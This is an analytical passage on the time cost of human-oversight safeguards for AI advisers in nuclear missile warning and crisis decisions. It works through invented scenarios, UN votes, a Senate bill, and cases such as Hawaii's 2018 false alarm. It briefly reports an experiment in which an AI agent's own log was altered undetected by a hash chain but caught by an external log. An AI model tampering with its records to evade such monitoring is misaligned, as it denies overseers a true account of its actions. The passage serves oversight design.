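The commitments to keep AI under human "control and oversight" could add almost any amount of delay, depending on what oversight means. If it means that an officer can switch off a faulty system, it adds no delay on a normal day. If it means that someone must check every AI output in the warning network, the queues described for human sign-off could form in the few minutes before a president's call. The RSIS analysts rightly say that governments still have to settle what counts as control and oversight.

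### Was speed the American objection?

The United States voted against resolution 80/23, but its official explanation doesn't indicate that it feared slower decisions. It gave its reasons jointly with the United Kingdom and France in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), dated 31 October, after the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft. The three governments objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their own promise of human control. They didn't mention time, or rivals who might decide faster.

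Their complaint has some basis. The benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it doesn't mention how AI might make missile warning more accurate. The three governments may have counted faster decisions among the benefits, given what Cotton had told the Senate in March, but they didn't say so.

The three governments mentioned the speed of nuclear decisions only once in the same statement, when they responded to a different resolution. Its sponsors had described extended deterrence, the promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons, as "hastening nuclear decision-making". The governments replied that this description "does not reflect reality".

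The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions adds nothing about the one on AI in nuclear command and refers readers to the joint statement. The United States was blunter in its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, saying that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation". That is closer to an argument about how fast AI is fielded than about how long a president takes to decide. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects both votes with President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. He may be right about the motive, but the United States didn't give that reason for its vote on nuclear command.

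No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS, Russia voted no because it thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks beyond nuclear command, control and communications and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems. China's reasoning resembled that of the Western powers. RSIS doesn't report that any nuclear-armed state thought human control would make it too slow.

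The resolution's supporters were concerned that AI-driven decision-making could lead to "shortened action and response windows", especially at the point of launch. A state that believes its rival can fire within two minutes may feel it has to be able to do the same, and human control on both sides would give each more time. But the resolution has no way to check for human control, and a government can hardly inspect its rival's launch software during a crisis. Shanahan adds that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A public promise may therefore help a little, even if nobody can verify it.

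### The launch provision in the Senate's defence bill

Congress has considered writing the authority ban into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

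The phrase seems to bar AI only from making the decision. But a lawyer could argue that a president who reads an AI forecast before ordering a strike has used AI for the decision, which would make the provision a ban on AI advice as well. Senator Gillibrand's separate bill, which contained the senior-approval rule, would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee didn't adopt that part.

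On the narrower reading, the provision would not delay a president, but a ban on AI in targeting could. Planners choose most nuclear targets years in advance, but in a long crisis they might have to find mobile launchers that had moved, and to do it without AI. If the search took three hours by hand and half an hour with AI, the ban would delay the option of striking those launchers by two and a half hours, though it would not necessarily delay the president's decision.

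The launch provision had unusually broad support for a limit on military AI. Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The Republican majority accepted the committee's wider text on autonomous weapons and AI, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters evidently saw no conflict between adopting them rapidly and keeping launch decisions with humans. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand among those against.

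The provision was not yet law in early December 2026. House and Senate committee leaders were still combining their bills after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Legal 500 had reported in November that the hardest disputes were over total spending and a possible return to military action against Iran. Neither issue has much to do with AI. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that negotiators might release the final package within days. They had not yet released it, and it was unclear whether the launch provision was still in it.

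## The safeguards combined in a short crisis and a long one

A government that adopts these safeguards will run several of them at once, so delays that are harmless on their own could add up. The total delay depends mostly on how staff arrange the safeguards. Staff can lose a great deal of time if they do one check after another and ask for permission only once the crisis has begun. They lose much less if they settle permissions beforehand, keep logs in the background and have a second team work at the same time as the AI adviser. Two invented crises, a missile warning and a naval blockade, show how large the difference is.

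### Seven minutes for the president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial, minute-by-minute estimate of how the United States would respond to missiles from Russia. Satellites detect the launch at minute 1, and early-warning crews report how confident they are by minute 4. The president joins a call, hears the options by minute 10 and has until minute 17 to decide. Sending and authenticating the order takes until minute 22, and firing all the land-based missiles takes until minute 27, when the first Russian warheads land.

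That gives the president seven minutes. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, allows "at best 2-3 minutes".

We assume that the crew uses an AI adviser to compare the satellite data with earlier launches, and can't report until the adviser's one-paragraph assessment has passed every check. We also assume that an officer needs one minute to approve the paragraph, or 30 seconds if they have already judged the raw data. The other times come from earlier examples, several of which are also invented.

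| Safeguard | Badly arranged | Well arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Logging 100 requests | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Permission for this use | 10 minutes, by calling the supplier | None; the contract already allows it |
| Provenance labels | 50 seconds for ten labels | 9 seconds to read one and repeat it aloud |
| Human sign-off | 5 minutes, including 4 to reach the officer | 30 seconds; the officer is in the room |
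| Call to the sensor site | 2 minutes, after sign-off | None; a colleague calls while the crew judges the alarm |
| Ban on AI ordering a launch | None | None |
| Total | 17 minutes 50 seconds | 39 seconds |

The speed objection is right about the bad arrangement. The crew reports almost 18 minutes late, and the president's briefing ends at 27 minutes 50 seconds, after warheads have begun to land. Dropping the call to the supplier wouldn't be enough, because the other checks still take longer than the president's seven minutes.

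In the good arrangement, the president still has 6 minutes 21 seconds. On NTI's estimate, though, 39 seconds is between a fifth and a third of the time available, and a government might reasonably decide that the AI assessment isn't worth the delay and leave the adviser out of missile warning. If the government keeps the adviser, it must save the crew more than 39 seconds to give the president any extra time.

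Neither total includes waiting for radar. Blair expects ground radars to detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating, so requiring radar confirmation would leave two to seven minutes. If the president chose to wait, which a Carnegie Endowment essay (2019) calls "decide under attack", the radars would have time to detect the missiles and the AI's assessment could be checked for longer.

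### Three days for a cabinet

In the second crisis, a rival's navy stops merchant ships from reaching an ally's ports, and ministers have to decide whether to send warships to escort them. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Ministers have three days, or 4,320 minutes, before the ally runs short of fuel.
- Staff draft the options six times, and the AI adviser takes one minute for each draft.
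- Ministers can't use a draft until 25 minutes after staff ask for it, because they are also waiting for the ally's latest answer.
- A second team needs 20 minutes to make its own assessment. It disagrees with the adviser about two of the drafts, and staff spend 20 minutes discussing each disagreement.
- Staff want to use the adviser for a task that nobody foresaw, and the only official who can approve it is on a six-hour flight.
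- Ministers must wait 30 minutes between deciding to use force and giving the order.

In the bad arrangement, an officer spends 13 minutes on sign-off, and staff then spend 50 minutes checking ten passages with vague labels. The second team starts only after that. Including one minute for drafting, the whole process takes 84 minutes, so each draft is 59 minutes late.

In the good arrangement, the second team starts when the adviser does and finishes after 20 minutes. By then a deputy already in the room has spent nine minutes approving the draft, and a colleague has spent five checking the one passage labelled as relying on a weak source. The draft is ready five minutes before ministers need it. A disagreement extends the 20 minutes to 40, which makes the two drafts affected 15 minutes late.

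| Cause of delay | Badly arranged | Well arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the unforeseen task | 360 minutes | None; a deputy can grant it |
| Checking six drafts | 354 minutes | None |
| Two disagreements | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Pause before using force | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 784 minutes | 60 minutes |

The bad arrangement takes 13 hours, or 18% of the three days, and the good one takes an hour, or 1.4%. About half of the difference comes from naming a deputy. The rest comes mainly from starting the second team earlier and writing better labels, and none of it comes from shortening the officer's review of the main claims.

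The one-hour figure depends on those 25 minutes of waiting, so a planner shouldn't count on it. If the ally always answered at once, every minute of checking would delay the ministers, and the total delay would rise to 184 minutes, which is still only 4.3% of the three days.

### When each safeguard takes time

The delays in this table assume the good arrangement.

| Safeguard | When it takes time | Missile warning | Blockade | Protection left if rushed |
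|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | As the adviser works | Under a second | Seconds at most | All of it, since nobody has to hurry |
| Provenance marking | When people read a label or check a source | 9 seconds | None; up to 5 minutes a draft without slack | A warning, but no check of the source |
| Testing and permissions | Before the crisis | None | None | A short trial finds only frequent faults |
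| Human sign-off | Before anyone uses the output | 30 seconds | None; up to 9 minutes a draft without slack | Very little if the officer doesn't check the claims |
| Independent analysis | While the adviser works, then in any discussion | None | 15 minutes for each disagreement | Much of it, if leaders still hear both answers |
| Required pause | Between the decision and the order | Waived under attack | 30 minutes | Almost none |
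| Launch-decision ban | Never, if it covers only the order to fire | None | None; up to 108 minutes of extra drafting if it covers advice | All of it, since nobody has to hurry |

Human sign-off is the worst of these safeguards because it takes time during the crisis. Officials who rush it lose most of the benefit and still spend some of the time. Rushing an independent team does less harm because even a short second opinion can reveal that the first is doubtful.

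The entry for logging needs a qualification, because a hash chain can't reveal an event that the adviser's own software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed or invented 28 events in the log that an AI agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. A government should therefore have a separate program record what goes into and out of the adviser.

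### What checklists did to time and error in surgery

Surgical teams also have to check their work when delay is dangerous. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study of simulated surgical crises in which teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps without a checklist and 6% with one. In a simulated surgical ward, a similar aid cut the share of critical steps staff missed from 33% to 10%.

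Checklists don't seem to make operations longer, but it is safer to expect no effect on time than a saving. *Safer and faster* reports that dental implant operations shortened by a median of 15 minutes, from an average of about 75, probably because staff fetched materials and consulted colleagues less often. *Impact of surgical checklists on the time of surgical processes* also found shorter times at a teaching hospital, but it cites a North American study of 7,265 orthopaedic operations that found no significant change in operating time, and an Australian study that found no change in the waits before and after surgery.

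These results carry over only partly. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* distinguishes routine checklists that teams use before surgery from those that guide them through an emergency. The time measurements come from routine checklists and the large reductions in error come from simulated emergencies, so they don't prove that a check during an emergency causes no delay.

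Doctors also know most of the right steps for a cardiac arrest, but nobody has a similar list of steps for a blockade. A checklist could remind staff to call the sensor site or open the report behind the main claim, but it couldn't help them much in judging whether a rival would fire on an escort ship.

### Small delays and one busy officer

Even if a real headquarters has hundreds of small checks, those made by computers add little time in total. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 174 microseconds to check a request's identity and permissions and log it. At that rate, ten thousand requests in a row would take under two seconds, although the test ran on one laptop and didn't include heavy load.

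Staffing is a bigger problem, because one person can't do two tasks at once. Suppose during the blockade one officer has to approve each draft, check the doubtful passage and make the second assessment. Including drafting, the work takes 35 minutes, so every draft is at least ten minutes late. The total delay rises from 60 minutes to 130.

Relying on the same person for two safeguards does more harm in the missile warning. If the officer who judges the alarm also has to call the sensor site, the delay grows from 39 seconds to 2 minutes 39 seconds, which is more than a third of the president's time. The head of US Strategic Command would be a poor choice to approve AI output, because in Blair's timeline that officer is being briefed on the threat and then briefing the president. Blair also notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, even in exercises, so a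 safeguard shouldn't depend on one of them being there.

The critic is right that tasks planned to run at the same time can end up running one after another because they need the same person. Planners can find most of these clashes by writing the names of the person responsible and a deputy beside each task. A small headquarters may not have enough people, and it would then do better to drop a low-value check than to give everything to its best officer.

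### Rare failures that an average hides

The average response time of a large computer system can be misleading. If a request has to wait for 100 servers, and each is independently slow one time in 100, about 63% of requests will be delayed by at least one slow server. A common remedy is to send a second copy of the request after a short wait and use whichever answer arrives first. A headquarters could similarly call a deputy if the first approver hasn't answered within 30 seconds.

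The arithmetic applies to any process with many parts that all have to finish. The remedy doesn't transfer as well, because a backup helps only if it isn't slow for the same reason as the original. One cyberattack could stall both servers, and one traffic jam could delay both officers.

A check that stops the whole system is much worse than a slow one. On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services began rejecting requests because the program that checks permissions and quotas had crashed. Ventrata, a company affected by the failure, reproduces Google's account in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier without ever running the faulty part of the code. A policy change with blank fields then reached every region within seconds and triggered the fault.

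Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had also built an off switch for the new check, but applying it everywhere took about 40 minutes. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes because the programs all restarted at once and overloaded a database.

Suppose a government's check blocked its AI adviser for 40 minutes in one crisis out of 1,000. The average delay would be only 2.4 seconds, but if that crisis were a missile warning, staff would be without the adviser for the missile's whole flight. A ministry might also take longer than Google did to find the fault.

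Google said it would redesign the program to fail open, meaning requests go through if a check breaks down. Failing open suits a log but is dangerous for an identity check, because an intruder could get in by crashing the check. A better fallback there is a short list of crisis staff stored on a separate machine.

Some failures can be foreseen, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes an optional warning when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity. It also allows a backup log to record only part of what the main log records, which makes the backup easier to keep running.

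These measures make a blockage less likely but can't rule one out, so crews also need to practise working without the adviser. Switching it off without notice during an exercise would test whether they can.

### An adversary who sets off the checks

An adversary that knows the rules might try to cause delay. It could plant contradictory reports so that the adviser and the second team disagree, or forge labels that cast doubt on sound intelligence. Signatures make forged labels fairly easy to detect, but they don't help when a genuine sensor records a decoy.

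If the adversary in the blockade causes a disagreement about all six drafts instead of two, the delay, including the pause, rises from one hour to two. If staff limit each discussion to three minutes, they finish 23 minutes after asking for the draft, two minutes before ministers need it. The planted reports then cause no delay beyond the pause, although ministers have to decide with the disagreement unresolved. The adversary could force extra drafts by staging new events, but it could also do that to a government with no safeguards.

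The danger is greater in a missile warning. If the crew had to wait for two sensors to agree before reporting, an attacker could delay the president by jamming one. The crew should therefore report on time even if one sensor sends no data.

Dropping the checks wouldn't protect a government from this kind of deception. An adversary that can plant a contradictory report can also plant a false one, and staff would be more likely to believe it without a second assessment. Staff who know an adversary is provoking disagreements may also start to ignore real ones, which is a harder problem. Checking a few passages at random, as well as those with doubtful labels, would help a little because the adversary couldn't predict which ones staff would check.

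### Officials who hesitate

Unclear rules can cause a delay even when no rule requires one. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the public of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Missile attack false alarm in Hawaii raises question*.

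The agency didn't need anyone's permission to correct the alert. Officials knew this but thought it prudent to ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for advice first, according to DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a federal inspector's report.

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert went out | |
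| 8:12 | Officials stopped further transmission | 5 |
| 8:26 | They called FEMA and left a message | 14 |
| 8:30 | They called again and got through | 4 |
| 8:45 | They sent the correction | 15 |

Caution explains only part of the delay. The software had no ready-made message for a false alarm, so staff had to create one during the confusion. The Hawaii Department of Defense (2018) considered this lack of preparation the main cause. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes the Federal Communications Commission's conclusion that reasonable safeguards, had Hawaii adopted them beforehand, would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

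The Hawaii case involved no AI, and officials who had just frightened a whole state had unusual reasons to be careful. But it resembles the case of a duty officer who is allowed to use an AI adviser without asking permission and telephones a lawyer anyway. A clear rule would have helped less than practice and a prepared message, because the officials already knew the rule. For an AI adviser, exercises should include a case in which the officer has to act alone within a time limit, with nobody answering the telephone.

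### Cheap rules that grow

A safeguard that takes little time when a government adopts it might take much longer a few years later. After a scandal, for example, officials might extend sign-off from the final recommendation to every summary and translation behind it. If each of the six drafts in the blockade used 40 outputs and each review took three minutes, total review time would grow from 54 minutes to 12 hours. Officials have an incentive to add checks because people may blame them for a disaster that a check could have prevented, but seldom blame them for a delay of a few minutes.

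This objection is hard to answer, because no wording can bind every later government. A rule can at least specify which outputs need approval, how long a review may take and what happens when the time runs out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* warns that approving every action separately may encourage automation bias, and suggests giving permission for a defined batch instead. In the blockade, an officer could approve 40 routine translations together for background use, then check only those that support a main claim.

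A safeguard with too many steps may also stop protecting people before it causes much delay, because busy people skip steps. In *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, Abdel-Rehim, Morritt and Perks (2011) reviewed the treatment of 90 patients at a British hospital. With the old checklist, teams performed the required "time out", a pause to confirm the details of the operation, in only 30% of cases. After the hospital adopted the World Health Organization's checklist, teams recorded the pause in 80% of cases, though they may have ticked the box without everyone stopping to listen.

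A government could watch for both problems by timing its reviews in regular exercises and planting a few errors in the AI's drafts. If reviews take longer each year, the rule is probably growing. If they stay quick but reviewers miss more of the planted errors, staff have probably stopped checking.
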